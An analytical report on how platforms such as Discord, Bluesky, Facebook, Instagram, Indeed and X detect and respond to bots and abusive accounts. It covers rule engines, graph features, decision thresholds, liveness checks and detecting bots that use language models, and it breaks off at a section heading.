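A rule pairs a condition written by a person with what happens when an action meets it. One rule at the social network Bluesky labels an account as a spammer if it is new, comes from a listed country and posts a link to a known T-shirt spam site. Miller and Ayu's *Osprey* describes the software that runs such rules at the chat service Discord. It checks some actions while the user waits and others shortly after they go through. In December 2025, Discord had 2,288 rules and checked about 400 million actions a day. About 500 rules ran on the average action, for a total of about 200 billion rule runs a day. Staff can add a rule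 in minutes without releasing a new version of the software.

Bluesky also uses Osprey, which processes over 45 million events a day there and takes more than 100,000 automatic enforcement actions, according to Chang's *How Bluesky Transformed their Safety Operations with Osprey*. The average is about 520 events a second, but peaks exceed 5,900, so the system must be able to handle more than ten times its average load. Chang was writing for ROOST, the organisation that distributes Osprey, and does not say how many of the enforcement actions were mistakes.

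Rules can stop a lot of abuse early. Meta says it detects millions of fake accounts a day, often within minutes of their creation, on top of those it blocks at sign-up. But Xu and colleagues point out that engineers write rules cautiously to avoid false positives, and that a rule may trigger only after some abuse has happened. If a shop blocks accounts at their 20th rating in an hour, every bot gets 19 ratings through, and an operator who discovers the limit can stop at 19 an hour.

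### Thirty milliseconds at a job site

*Defending Job Platforms from Non-Genuine Applications Using Layered Detection and Anomaly Modeling* (Gangula, Alluri and colleagues, 2026) describes a fast model that combines several signals while the user waits. It runs at the job site Indeed, which receives tens of millions of applications a week, and must decide within 30 milliseconds. To save time, one program updates each visitor's signals as events arrive and keeps them in memory. When the visitor is about to apply, the model only has to fetch six values and score them, which typically takes about 15 milliseconds.

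Two of the values are the number of applications in the last minute and in the last hour. Another is the time from starting the form to reaching the preview page, and a time under about three seconds suggests a script. The others are whether the browser marks the clicks as genuine, whether the visitor touched a form field that people can't see, and a risk score from Google's reCAPTCHA service. The team had tried more than 25 signals, but the extra ones slowed the system and added little.

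The model is an isolation forest, the method LinkedIn uses to produce training labels. Every night, Indeed retrains it on the last four weeks of traffic. About 96 per cent of applications pass, 3 per cent pass but are logged for later study, and under 1 per cent lead to a CAPTCHA. If the scoring service fails, every application passes, so an outage lets bots in but doesn't block job seekers.

Gangula and colleagues report that suspected abuse fell by 10.23 per cent, a modest gain. They also report a false-positive rate below 5 per cent, but this seems to be the share of flagged applications that later turned out well, for example because the employer hired the applicant. Most genuine applicants don't get the job, so the real share of mistakes could be much higher. The system also doesn't yet use links between accounts, devices and IP addresses, so 1,000 accounts run by one operator could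 pass as ordinary applicants if each applies slowly.

### The cost of waiting

Gathering data about an account's neighbours takes longer than a user will wait, so platforms do it in the background. Suppose a shop runs a network model once a day and each run takes four hours. If a bot starts at a random time, the next run begins 12 hours later on average and produces its result four hours after that. At one rating a minute, the bot will have posted an average of 960 ratings by then. The shop can delete them all, but some customers will already have bought the product. *Predictive Response Optimization* (Wilson, Goh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, describes the same problem with spam, which users can post faster than a slow classifier can remove.

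Human reviewers can examine only a tiny share of the activity. If Discord's rules sent them one action in 1,000, they would receive 400,000 cases a day, enough for 2,000 people handling 200 each. On YouTube, people were the first to flag only 0.3 per cent of the comments removed in that quarter. Reviewers' verdicts also serve as training labels, but they arrive late. The job site Indeed waits 14 days before it labels a challenged application, and He and Loh say that reliable fraud labels take weeks or months.

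*Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that AI was doing half of Meta's content review in June 2026, and that Meta expected this share to grow by the end of the year. This could greatly increase the number of cases Meta reviews. However, an AI reviewer may make some of the same mistakes as the detectors it is checking, so its verdicts are weaker evidence of the detectors' accuracy.

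### Deep Entity Classification

Facebook's Deep Entity Classification (DEC) is one of the best-documented background systems. It looks for abusive accounts that earlier checks have missed, including fake or hijacked accounts and those run by spammers and scammers. By 2021 it had been running for more than two years and had led Facebook to deactivate hundreds of millions of accounts.

Xu and colleagues distinguish between direct features, which describe the account itself, and deep features, which summarise whatever the account has links to. An account's age is a direct feature, and the average age of its friends' accounts is a deep one. If an account is three years old but its four friends' accounts are two, three, three and four days old, its own age looks reassuring, but the three-day average among its friends looks suspicious. "Deep" here refers to following links outwards, not to deep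 neural networks.

The links can lead to people, groups, photos, posts, devices or IP addresses. Engineers choose a path, such as from an account to its groups and then to the photos in them, and a program summarises every direct feature of the items at the end of that path. For numbers, it calculates the minimum, maximum, average, variance and two percentiles. For categories such as home country, it calculates measures such as the entropy and the share held by the most common value. With 100 numerical features and six summaries of each, 30 paths would give 18,000 deep features, and DEC has over 20,000.

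These features are hard for an attacker to control. The operator of a fake account decides how many friend requests it sends, but not how many its friends send. Making real friends takes many requests, and strangers reject a lot of them, which other detectors can pick up. The operator could link fake accounts only to one another, but a large group with no outside friends looks suspicious. If the group has outside friends, nearly all the deep features will include data from some real people, because most of these features reach two steps out. The operator also can't see what values are normal for a group of friends.

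An attacker might try to frame an innocent user by sending them friend requests from fake accounts. DEC ignores requests that the user has not accepted, and one bad friend is not enough to get an account flagged. A user who accepts many requests from fake accounts could still be flagged, but flagged users can ask for a human review.

These protections would be weaker on a review site, where a bot needs nobody's consent to link itself to a product.

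DEC does not use an account's direct features. An earlier experimental spam detector included whether a user posted links. Because spammers post links much more often than other people, the model came to rely on that one feature and flagged almost everyone who posted a link. Spammers could also have evaded it by putting the web address in a picture.

### Keeping the cost down

An account with 500 friends, each of whom has 500 more, has up to 250,000 accounts two steps away. DEC therefore uses at most 50 neighbours for each deep feature and picks them at random if there are more. It draws a new sample at each check, so repeated checks cover different parts of the account's network. It also reuses earlier results if they are recent enough.

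Facebook would ideally recheck an account after every action, but this would take too much computing. DEC instead waits for a "cool-down period" between checks, which gets longer as the account spends more time active on Facebook. This makes sense for most accounts, because long-standing users have already passed many checks. But if a thief took over an account that had been reviewing novels since 2014, it would be among those that wait longest for a recheck, and Facebook would have to rely on other systems to react sooner.

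Changing the system also takes a lot of computation. When engineers add one new fact about each account, they change the deep features of every account within two steps of it. Facebook therefore calculates the old and new sets of features side by side and switches models only when the new set is complete.

### Rough labels first, careful labels second

People at Facebook label accounts by looking at hundreds of signals for each one, which is accurate but slow. They had labelled 240,000 accounts for training, half of them abusive. That was too few for a model with 20,000 features, because some features would match the labels by chance. Xu and colleagues therefore trained DEC in two stages.

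The first stage used labels Facebook already had from user reports, its rules and attacks it had recognised. These covered about 30 million fake accounts, 780,000 hijacked ones, 620,000 spammers and 620,000 scammers. The researchers added 260 million accounts that Facebook had never acted against, and assumed they were benign. Reviewers checked a sample of the rough labels and found that 90 to 95 per cent were correct.

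The researchers trained a neural network to predict all four kinds of abuse at once from the deep features. Its three layers reduced the features to 512, then 64, then 32 numbers, and it made its predictions from those 32. After training, the researchers discarded the predictions and kept the 32 numbers as an embedding of the account.

The second stage took the embedding as input and learned from the 240,000 human labels. It used seven small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors left by the ones before it. Over half of the rough labels for abuse came from Facebook's rules, so the first stage partly learned to imitate those rules. Training the second stage on human labels could correct this.

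### What DEC achieved

The researchers tested DEC on 60,000 accounts that had passed Facebook's early checks, such as those at registration and login. They compared it with a model that used about 100 measures of each account's own behaviour, and with a version of DEC trained only on the rough labels.

| Model | AUC | Recall at 95% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Account's own behaviour | 0.81 | Never reached 95% precision |
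| Deep features, rough labels only | 0.89 | 22% |
| Deep features, both sets of labels | 0.90 | 50% |

Deep features clearly helped, although some of the gain may have come from the extra labels, because the behaviour model was trained only on human labels. Adding the second stage barely changed the AUC but more than doubled recall at high precision, which matters more to a platform that wants to avoid punishing genuine users.

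Half of the accounts in this test were abusive, a far higher share than on Facebook itself. If 5 per cent had been abusive, the threshold that gave 95 per cent precision would have given only about 50 per cent precision. Xu and colleagues also tested DEC on 16,000 accounts drawn at random from the whole platform, including abusive accounts that other systems had already caught. DEC's recall there was 98.1 per cent at 95 per cent precision, so its lower recall in the first test largely reflects how hard it was to detect the accounts that other systems had missed.

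On the live site, reviewers checked samples of the accounts that DEC flagged. Over one month, the three-day average precision never fell below 97 per cent. Facebook was presumably using a stricter threshold than the one in the test, which would have lowered recall.

Reviewers also labelled 20,000 randomly chosen users a day and found that 3.8 per cent of accounts were abusive. By adding back the accounts DEC had removed, the researchers estimated that the share would have been 5.2 per cent without it. DEC therefore removed about 27 per cent of the abusive accounts that other systems had left, which is a rough measure of its live recall. The estimate assumes that no other system would have caught those accounts later. It also counts any replacement accounts that attackers created after DEC's removals, which they might not have needed without DEC.

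Xu and colleagues believe that attackers had not adapted to DEC. The share of abusive accounts, and the part of it that DEC removed, stayed fairly steady during the month they studied. Facebook had also received no reports of adaptation since DEC's launch, whereas attackers had sometimes adapted to earlier detectors within hours. A month is a short period, though, and attackers who had found a way around DEC would have had good reason to hide it.

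DEC used 0.7 per cent of Facebook's computing power worldwide, but the accounts it removed had been using more than that, so Facebook saved computing power overall. DEC also cut the human work needed to find abusive accounts by 15 to 20 per cent. A small review site might not make the same saving in computing power, since a bot that posts one review uses very little.

DEC is less effective on accounts with few links or little activity. Xu and colleagues consider this acceptable because such accounts have less effect on Facebook and its users. These accounts can do more harm to a shop, because bots that each post a single rating can still shift a product's average.

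## From a score to a decision: false alarms, challenges and removal

Once a detector has scored a comment or an account, the platform has to decide whether to act and how harshly. Most comments come from people, so even a detector that rarely makes mistakes can flag many genuine users.

### Precision when bots are rare

Let b be the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. Out of everything a platform checks, the detector correctly flags a share b × r and wrongly flags a share (1 − b) × f. Precision is therefore:

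precision = br / (br + (1 − b)f)

Suppose a platform receives a billion comments a day and 1 per cent of them are automated. That makes 10 million automated comments and 990 million genuine ones. A detector with 90 per cent recall flags 9 million of the automated comments. Its false-positive rate determines how many genuine comments it also flags.

| False-positive rate | Genuine comments flagged per day | Precision |
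|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9 million | 48% |
| 0.1% | 990,000 | 90% |
| 0.01% | 99,000 | 99% |

At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, more than half of the comments the platform flags are genuine. Even at 0.01 per cent, it wrongly flags more than one comment a second.

If only 0.1 per cent of comments were automated, precision in the middle row would fall from 90 to 47 per cent. A platform that drives most of its bots away should therefore expect a larger share of its flags to be wrong, even though the detector is as good as before. It can use a looser threshold where bots are common, such as among accounts created that day, but it will then flag more honest newcomers.

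### Choosing a threshold

Wilson and colleagues describe two common ways to limit mistakes, setting a minimum precision or setting a maximum false-positive rate. The platform's engineers then test the detector on labelled examples and pick the lowest threshold that meets the limit, because that gives the highest recall.

Precision is an average over all flagged comments, so a precision target can hide many mistakes near the threshold. Suppose a strict threshold flags 8 million automated comments and 99,000 genuine ones a day, while a looser one flags 9 million and 990,000. The looser threshold has a precision of 90 per cent, but the extra comments it flags are 1 million automated ones and 891,000 genuine ones, so nearly half of the extra flags are wrong.

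A platform can also compare the harms directly. Suppose it judges that removing a genuine comment is 19 times as bad as leaving up an automated one. If p is the probability that a comment is automated, removing it does more good than harm when p > 19(1 − p), that is, when p is above 95 per cent.

A challenge, such as a CAPTCHA, needs much less certainty than removal. Suppose it stops 80 per cent of bots, and that bothering a genuine user with it is half as bad as leaving up one automated comment. The challenge is then worthwhile when 0.8p > 0.5(1 − p), or when p is above about 38 per cent. Having a challenge available also raises the threshold for removal, because removal now has to be better than both the challenge and doing nothing. With these numbers, removal is the best option only when p is above about 99 per cent.

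These calculations work only if the scores are real probabilities, so that about 95 per cent of the comments scored 0.95 are automated. Many detectors' scores only rank comments, so the platform has to use labelled examples to measure what share of the comments in each score range is automated.

A challenge also provides new evidence. In the first row of the table, the detector flags 9 million automated comments and 9.9 million genuine ones. If the platform issues a challenge for every flagged comment, and 90 per cent of the bots fail but only 5 per cent of the people fail or give up, 8.1 million automated comments and 495,000 genuine ones remain flagged. This raises precision from 48 to 94 per cent, but people would have to complete millions of challenges a day to post ordinary comments.

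### The possible responses

Platforms have several responses between doing nothing and closing an account.

| Response | Effect on a bot | Cost to a genuine user |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | Small, if the script can click past the warning | A moment's delay |
| Slow down | Fewer posts, so a campaign takes longer | Busy users reach the limit |
| Hide or rank lower | Fewer people see its posts | Fewer readers, perhaps without knowing why |
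| Ask for proof of a live person | Stops it, or costs its operator time | An interruption, or a lockout for anyone who can't do the test |
| Remove the post or account | Stops it until the operator opens another account | Loss of the post, or of everything in the account |

Some platforms use these responses in order. Wilson and colleagues describe YouTube's system, which starts with a warning, then temporarily restricts a channel's posting after each strike, and removes the channel after three strikes in 90 days. Strikes give a person who didn't know the rules a chance to learn them. They protect less well against a detector's mistakes, because a person whose habits set off the detector once will probably set it off again.

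X deletes bot accounts and also hides some replies as possible spam. *X Is Fighting an AI Bot Problem* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that X hid 34 of the 59 replies to a post by the investor Paul Graham. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said that 95 per cent of "those replies" came from language-model bots. If he meant the hidden ones, about two of the 34 came from people. Hiding a reply is gentler than deleting it, but people whose replies are hidden may assume that nobody was interested and never complain.

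### Blocking and delayed removal on Instagram

How visible a response is also affects how quickly bot operators get around it. DeKoven, Pottinger and colleagues (2018), in *Following Their Footsteps*, tested this on five services that automated their customers' own Instagram accounts, using passwords the customers supplied. Instalex, Instazood and Boostgram used the accounts to follow strangers and like their posts, hoping some would do the same in return. Hublaagram and Followersgratis made their customers' accounts like and follow one another.

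Hublaagram had more than a million active users, and the researchers estimated its revenue at about $900,000 a month. Over 24,000 customers had paid $15 each to keep their accounts from being used to like and follow others.

Instagram didn't want to close these accounts, because their owners also used them normally. The researchers set a daily limit on likes and follows and acted only on likes and follows above it. The services operated through a small number of networks (blocks of internet addresses that belong to one organisation). On networks that also carried ordinary users, the researchers set the limit at the 99th percentile of ordinary accounts' daily activity, so it would affect at most 1 per cent of them. On networks that carried only the services' traffic, they used a much lower limit. They calculated the limits once, at the start of each experiment, so that operators couldn't shift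 them by changing their behaviour.

DeKoven and colleagues compared blocking, which made an action fail at once, with delayed removal, which let a follow go through but deleted it a day later. Instagram could not use delayed removal on likes. In a six-week experiment in 2017, the researchers assigned a tenth of Instagram accounts to each response and left another tenth alone for comparison. In a second experiment, they applied delayed removal to 90 per cent of the services' accounts for about a week, then blocking for another week.

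| Experiment | Reaction to blocking | Reaction to delayed removal |
|---|---|---|
| Follows, a tenth of accounts | Immediate: services dropped below the limit, then kept testing it | None |
| Likes, a tenth of accounts | Only Hublaagram reacted, after about three weeks | Not tested |
| Follows, 90% of accounts | Services cut back to the limit | None |

The speed of the reaction suggests that the services detected blocks automatically, and the researchers found public code that did this for one of them. Hublaagram may have taken three weeks to react because it first had to write such code for likes.

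For several more months, Instagram kept blocking likes and deleting follows after a day. All the services eventually escaped the blocks by moving their likes to other networks, one of them through a large set of relay computers. Instalex and Instazood eventually moved their follows back to the original network, where Instagram was still deleting follows. But blocking did hurt Hublaagram, which after a few months listed everything it sold as "out of stock".

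DeKoven and colleagues conclude that delayed removal works better in the long run. Their experiments are good evidence that operators don't notice it, but weaker evidence that it protects other users. A follow that lasts a day can still persuade a stranger to follow back, which is what three of the services were selling. A fake rating on a shop's site could likewise mislead buyers for a day. The shop could prevent some of this by immediately leaving suspect ratings out of the average and deleting them later.

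Delayed removal can also hide mistakes. The researchers received only a handful of complaints from genuine users, but few people would notice if some of their follows disappeared overnight.

### Choosing the response by prediction

Wilson and colleagues, at Meta, argue that platforms should worry less about classifying accounts and more about choosing the right response to each one. Their system, Predictive Response Optimization (PRO), tries to minimise abuse while keeping various costs, such as harm to genuine users, within set budgets. For each account, it picks the response with the lowest predicted value of

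abuse + w × cost

If abuse is the number of spam posts and cost is the number of genuine posts lost, w is the number of spam posts the platform would put up with to save one genuine post. Suppose PRO makes the following predictions for an account, based on what happened with similar accounts:

| Response | Spam posts | Genuine posts lost | Total if w = 1 | Total if w = 5 | Total if w = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
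| Do nothing | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Show a CAPTCHA | 20 | 1 | 21 | 25 | 120 |
| Disable the account | 0 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 1,000 |

PRO would disable the account if w were 1, show a CAPTCHA if it were 5 and do nothing if it were 100.

The system retrains every day on the results of earlier responses. It adds some randomness to its predictions so that it occasionally tries a response it has little data on. A separate program simulates the effect of different weights on a sample of the previous day's accounts and keeps the weights that reduce abuse most without exceeding the budgets.

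Meta tested PRO in 2023 on scraping, not automated comments. It measured abuse by the number of scraping requests, giving more weight to those that returned more personal information. It measured the unwanted effects of enforcement by lost days of activity and bug reports, which users often file when a platform wrongly restricts them. The tests covered accounts that at least one automation detector had flagged, using thresholds with 90 per cent precision. Meta randomly assigned half of these accounts to PRO and half to its existing rules.

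| | Accounts | Weighted scraping per account, old rules | With PRO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 1.09 million | 16,700 | 6,830 | −59% |
| Facebook | 990,000 | 3,540 | 3,380 | −4.5% |

Neither test found a statistically significant rise in costs. The gain on Instagram was so large partly because the old rule there just disabled accounts above a certain score and did nothing to the rest. PRO could also use CAPTCHAs, text-message codes and warnings on Instagram, but not on Facebook. Facebook's old rules were more sophisticated, so its result is probably a better guide for a platform that already chooses its responses with some care.

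The finding that users were not harmed is less certain. Most of the accounts in the tests were automated, and Meta averaged the negative effects across all of them, which could hide harm to the minority who were genuine users. The activity measure also counts a scraper's active days as a benefit.

Earlier that year, PRO had been too harsh on people who used Instagram's mobile website. Engineers added activity on that site as a separate cost. Over the next week, activity there was 68 per cent higher than before the change, while scraping fell by 12 per cent. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed.

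PRO's main advantage may be that it adapts when a response stops working. A new warning on Instagram, which users had to acknowledge before continuing, cut scraping by 15 per cent at first, and PRO selected it 13 per cent of the time. A month later, some scrapers had learned to get past it, and PRO was selecting it only 4 per cent of the time. In another case, a bug trapped some users in a check that asked for photos of their face. PRO stopped using the check within two days, without engineers intervening.

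### When a customer looks like a scraper

In August 2026, Amazon admitted that its protections against scraping can block genuine customers. TechSpot's *Amazon blocked some shoppers from seeing reviews* (2026) reports that affected customers could see only eight reviews of each product and could not sort or filter them. To get full access back, they had to ask Amazon and wait up to five business days. Amazon called the cases isolated and would not disclose how many there were or what behaviour set off the block. Android Authority traces complaints back to November 2025.

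One of the customers, Fred Hall, was researching a dehumidifier. He usually reads a lot of reviews for details of particular features and checks low ratings for problems. Another, Sean Kaufman, often compares competing products and studies their reviews closely. Both said they used no AI browsing software. Scrapers also open page after page of reviews, but Amazon hasn't confirmed that the customers' reading caused the blocks. A third customer said the limit followed them across several accounts and remained after they cleared their cookies, which suggests that Amazon was recognising something else, such as their network address.

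False alarms often fall on people with unusual habits. The limit in the Instagram experiments affected at most 1 per cent of ordinary accounts on a network, but by design those were the most active ones. Frequent users also face more checks. If a detector wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of genuine comments, a person who posts ten a day can expect three or four false alarms a year, while someone who posts once a week can expect one in about 19 years. These figures assume that mistakes happen at random. Someone who dictates every comment, or who shares a network address with a bot, may be wrongly flagged far more often.

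Honest sellers can also suffer if a shop removes a burst of genuine reviews. Amazon notes that advertising or a good price can cause such bursts.

Platforms can correct some mistakes before they do any harm. X says in a California filing that people review some flagged content before the company acts, while its systems act on other content automatically. Appeals come after the harm, and they create a lot of work even if only a small share of users appeal. If users appealed over 5 per cent of the 990,000 genuine comments in the earlier example, the platform would receive 49,500 appeals a day, enough work for about 250 people handling 200 each. Bot operators can appeal as well.

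Amazon restored Hall's access after several days but did not tell him what had caused the block. This secrecy has a purpose, since the Instagram services used blocks to work out exactly where the limit was. But a customer who doesn't know what caused a block can't easily show that his behaviour was innocent, or avoid being blocked again.

### Proving that a person is there

A liveness check can clear a genuine user in less than a minute. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining liveness detection*, defines it as a way to tell whether a face, finger or voice belongs to a living person who is present rather than, for example, a photograph. In October 2026, X introduced such a check for accounts whose activity suggests a bot. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X adds liveness check to counter bots* that users can submit a selfie video or use Face ID or Touch ID, Apple's face and fingerprint readers. X plans to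 let people wave a hand at the camera instead.

Reddit announced something similar in March 2026. According to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*, Reddit asks only accounts that seem "fishy" to verify that they are human, and may restrict those that fail. PPC Land reports that Reddit also introduced a label for accounts that use automation in permitted ways, so those accounts don't have to pass as human.

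These checks show that a person was present at one moment, but not that the person wrote the comments. A paid reviewer would pass easily, and so would the man with 300 accounts if he answered every check himself. At 30 seconds each, the checks would take him two and a half hours. He could spare that time if the platform checked each account only once, but the extra work might ruin a business that sells ratings for pennies.

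Some people can't complete the challenge they are given. Google is testing a challenge that analyses video of a user's hand making gestures, and McNeal (2026) reports in *Google wants you to prove you're human* that people who can't do it get picture or sound puzzles instead. This keeps the site open to them, but a bot that can solve the puzzles could also request them.

### The argument over identity checks

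To stop one person from using 300 accounts to pass for 300 people, a platform has to recognise that person each time. This is the best argument for checking identity. Identity checks would also make it harder for a banned operator to return.

The drawback is that the platform, or a company it hires, has to keep something that identifies the user. The dating app Hinge explains in *Mandatory Liveness, Photo Verification, and Duplicate Account Detection* that it keeps numerical descriptions of a user's face for as long as the account exists, partly to find other accounts with the same face. Meta explains in *How are we using facial recognition technology to confirm your identity?* that, when it needs to confirm who owns an account, it compares a video selfie with the user's own photos and deletes the face data straight afterwards. This could help the owner of a hijacked account get it back,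 but once the data are gone, Meta can't use them to spot the same face on another account.

Identity checks could also drive away people with good reasons to hide their names. Neowin's *Reddit is considering using FaceID and passkeys to prove you're a human* points out that people use Reddit to confess secrets, ask about sensitive subjects and expose wrongdoing. Someone reviewing a clinic or a former employer may also want to stay anonymous. Even if the platform never publishes their names, a hacker could steal them or a court could demand them.

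Platforms can compromise between limiting repeat verification and protecting privacy. According to Google's *Take steps to gain access to certain features and services*, the company limits how often people can use the same device for verification. This makes it harder to verify many accounts and doesn't require Google to recognise anyone's face, but it can inconvenience a family that shares one phone. Reddit says it prefers outside services that would not tell it who a user is or learn the person's Reddit username. Such a service could, in principle, also confirm that the person had not already verified another account.

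Even a strict identity check would have done little against the Singapore review provider, whose paid posters could all have proved who they were.

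## What human-like text changes, and what it leaves in place

Platforms could once catch many bots by reading what they posted. A typical script pasted the same few sentences under every product, so a search for one sentence could lead to all of the operator's accounts. Ferrara's essay *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT* (2026, first published in 2023) lists repetition, certain keywords and a narrow range of sources among the content signals that early detectors used. These signals came from crude software, and better software has removed most of them.

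The change began before ChatGPT. In *Automated Crowdturfing Attacks and Defenses in Online Review Systems*, Cryan (2017) used a recurrent neural network to generate fake Yelp reviews and then adapted them. Neither the best statistical detectors of the time nor people in a survey could tell them from real reviews, and the people surveyed rated them highly for usefulness. Cryan's proposed defence relied on slight differences between the network's writing and the text it was trained on, which arise because the network loses information in training. Those differences have probably shrunk as models have improved.

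*Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (2019) describes a method that starts from one whole review, generates many new ones and discards any with the wrong sentiment. An operator could use it to turn one enthusiastic review into dozens with different wording, and a search for copied sentences would miss them.

### The 2023 botnet

The fox-8 network, on which researchers later tested a variant of digital DNA, was discovered because its operator was careless. At the time, ChatGPT refused forbidden requests with a stock reply that included the words "as an AI language model", and some bots posted the refusal as if it were a comment. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched Twitter for the phrase and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. They checked 100 of the accounts by hand, and 76 seemed to belong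 to people sharing ChatGPT's answers. Some of the others kept linking to the same three dubious news sites, so the researchers collected all 1,140 accounts that linked to any of them.

Most of the accounts were over seven years old. Their profiles were about cryptocurrency, and many occasionally posted stolen selfies. On average, 26 per cent of their tweets were original posts, 36 per cent were replies and 38 per cent were retweets or quotes. Only about 3 per cent of the tweets linked to the three sites, so someone looking at one account might easily have missed its purpose.

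The network was much easier to recognise as a group. The average bot had 74 followers, about 14 of which were other bots in the network. The number of followers from within the network was similar for every bot, whereas genuine users' follower counts vary enormously. The bots were also about 12 times as likely to reply to one another as accounts in a comparison group that had discussed AI.

Yang and Menczer tried several detectors on the accounts one at a time:

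- Botometer, a widely used bot detector with over 1,000 features, found almost none of them.
- GPTZero, a commercial AI-text detector, gave nearly everything a probability close to zero, including the refusals.
- OpenAI's own detector gave the refusals high scores, but its scores for the bots' other tweets varied from very low to very high.

Averaging the OpenAI scores for each account produced the F1 of 0.84 that the digital DNA variant later roughly matched. But when the researchers applied the same threshold to 1,986 random Twitter accounts, it flagged 815 (41 per cent). They examined the 250 highest-scoring accounts and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many of the others had posted only one or two very short tweets, and the detector gave high scores even to "thank you" and "amen".

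These tools are now old, but the experiment still shows that a detector can look fairly good when tested on equal numbers of bots and people, yet be almost useless on ordinary accounts.

### Why short reviews are hard to judge

Reviews give a text detector very little text to analyse. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) found an average length of 30 words in a sample of Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. That is roughly 160 characters, while GPTZero required at least 250 in 2023 and OpenAI's website required 1,000.

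In one study, 300 people tried to distinguish 25 real reviews from 25 that ChatGPT had written to resemble them. They were right 50.8 per cent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. They were too suspicious of positive reviews and too ready to believe negative fakes. Language models did no better on the same task and tended to classify fakes as real.

The test used only 50 reviews, too few to give a precise figure for reviews in general. It also used general-purpose language models, and a detector built for the job might do better. Meng and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which a model trained on generated reviews performed well, but they also cite research suggesting that such detectors may fail when the model that wrote the text is unknown.

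Generated text is easier to detect when it is longer. *Gen-Review* (2025) describes a test of a detector called Binoculars on academic peer reviews, which usually run to several paragraphs. Binoculars flagged all the generated reviews. It also flagged some that people had submitted, and the researchers could not determine whether those people had used AI.

Changes in an account's writing over time may still provide evidence. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) calls grammar mistakes and simple repetition obsolete as signs of a bot, but describes StyloCPA, a system that looks for sudden changes in the style of an account's posts. Such a change may mean the owner has sold the account or handed it over to software. It may also mean the owner has started using a chatbot for help with English, like the hotel guest who writes in her second language.

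### Katyal's case for account history

If wording no longer reveals bots, a platform could rely on facts that rewriting can't change. *Account-history features for social bot detection* (Katyal, 2026) tested this idea on 2,432 Twitter accounts. People had reviewed the profiles and labelled 1,045 (43 per cent) as bots.

One classifier used 24 account-history signals, including account age, follower count, average posts per day and the share of digits in the username. Another used 12 content signals from the profile description and a single tweet, such as their lengths and the number of links and hashtags. A third used both sets.

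Katyal then simulated an operator who makes bots' posts look more human. In the milder version, a program followed fixed rules to remove excess links, hashtags, mentions, capital letters and punctuation. In the harsher version, the program left the text unchanged and replaced the bots' content measurements with values typical of people.

| Signals | AUC in main test | AUC in rewriting test, before changes | After milder changes | After harsher changes |
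|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 0.830 | 0.842 | 0.785 | 0.466 |
| Account history | 0.977 | 0.981 | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| Both | 0.981 | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.978 |

Katyal concludes that platforms should use account history as their main evidence and content only as support. But the history classifier was bound to stay stable when tweets were rewritten, because rewriting a tweet can't change the age of the account that posted it. The study's real evidence is the AUC of 0.977, and there are good reasons to doubt that a platform would get the same result today.

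One problem is that the human accounts were much more prominent than the bots. Among the people, 46 per cent had a verified badge, compared with about 1 per cent of the bots. Averaged on the logarithmic scale that Katyal used, the people had about 9,800 followers and the bots about 175. The classifier was therefore partly separating prominent people from obscure accounts, and could easily misclassify an ordinary customer with 60 followers and no badge as a bot.

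Anyone can now buy a verified badge on X, which has made that signal much weaker. This alone might not hurt detection much, because the AUC fell by only about 0.001 when Katyal removed the group of signals that includes the badge. Account age mattered more. Katyal's bots were 3.9 years old on average and the people's accounts 6.6 years, measured as of 1 January 2018. That was almost five years before ChatGPT appeared, so none of these bots used a modern language model. Most of the fox-8 bots were over seven years old, so on age alone they would have looked more human than the average person in Katyal's data.

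The rewriting was also only a stand-in for a language model, which would change vocabulary and phrasing as well. Katyal acknowledges this and expects the true effect to lie between the two versions. The content classifier was already weak, because it counted links and capital letters without analysing the tweet's meaning.

Katyal's 24 "behavioral" signals include neither timestamps nor the order of actions. An account that posts every hour and one that posts in weekend bursts can average the same number of posts per day. The study therefore provides no evidence about whether timing and order still work against bots that use language models.

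Facebook had less success with signals from the account itself when it tested them on accounts that had already passed its early checks. Account history may be good at catching careless bots, which platforms mostly catch already, but much worse at finding the ones that remain.

### TRACE-Bot

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE-Bot*, tested a detector on accounts that do use language models. It has two channels. In the text channel, the older language model GPT-2 turns the name, description and other words in a profile into an embedding. The behaviour channel combines three sets of numbers:

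- profile facts, such as the follower count;
- two measures of how well the account's string of posts, replies and retweets compresses;
- scores from two AI-text detectors for the account's posts.

A small neural network then combines the two channels and classifies the account. Despite its name, the behaviour channel includes account-history and content signals.

The researchers trained TRACE-Bot on 60 per cent of each of two collections and tested it on 20 per cent. One collection combined the fox-8 bots with an equal number of people, and the other, BotSim-24, contained 1,906 simulated bots and 1,000 people. The researchers also removed parts of the input to see how each part affected the results.

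| Evidence used | Accuracy on fox-8 | Accuracy on BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Profile only | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| AI-text scores only | 82.2% | 79.5% |
| Action strings only | 88.2% | 55.0% |

The profile alone did as well as the full model on fox-8 and better on BotSim-24, so these results don't support the claim that the combination makes TRACE-Bot accurate. The high scores may also reflect how researchers assembled the data. The human accounts in fox-8 came from older studies, and their tweets predate the bots' by years. If Twitter's profile records changed in the meantime, a model could partly learn to tell old records from new ones. The BotSim-24 bots came from a simulation, which may have made their profiles distinctive.

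The action strings did fairly well on fox-8 but were little better than guessing on BotSim-24. When the researchers retested Pasricha and Hayes's older compression method, its accuracy also dropped, from 82 per cent on fox-8 to 53 per cent on BotSim-24. A routine that compresses well was apparently a flaw of one botnet and not something all language-model bots share.

Wang and colleagues describe TRACE-Bot as robust against advanced bot strategies, but their robustness tests varied only the amount of training data and the ratio of bots to people. None of the bots changed its behaviour to escape detection. The closest they came to testing it against stronger bots was using BotSim-24, which they consider the harder dataset.

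### X removes 42,000 chatbot accounts

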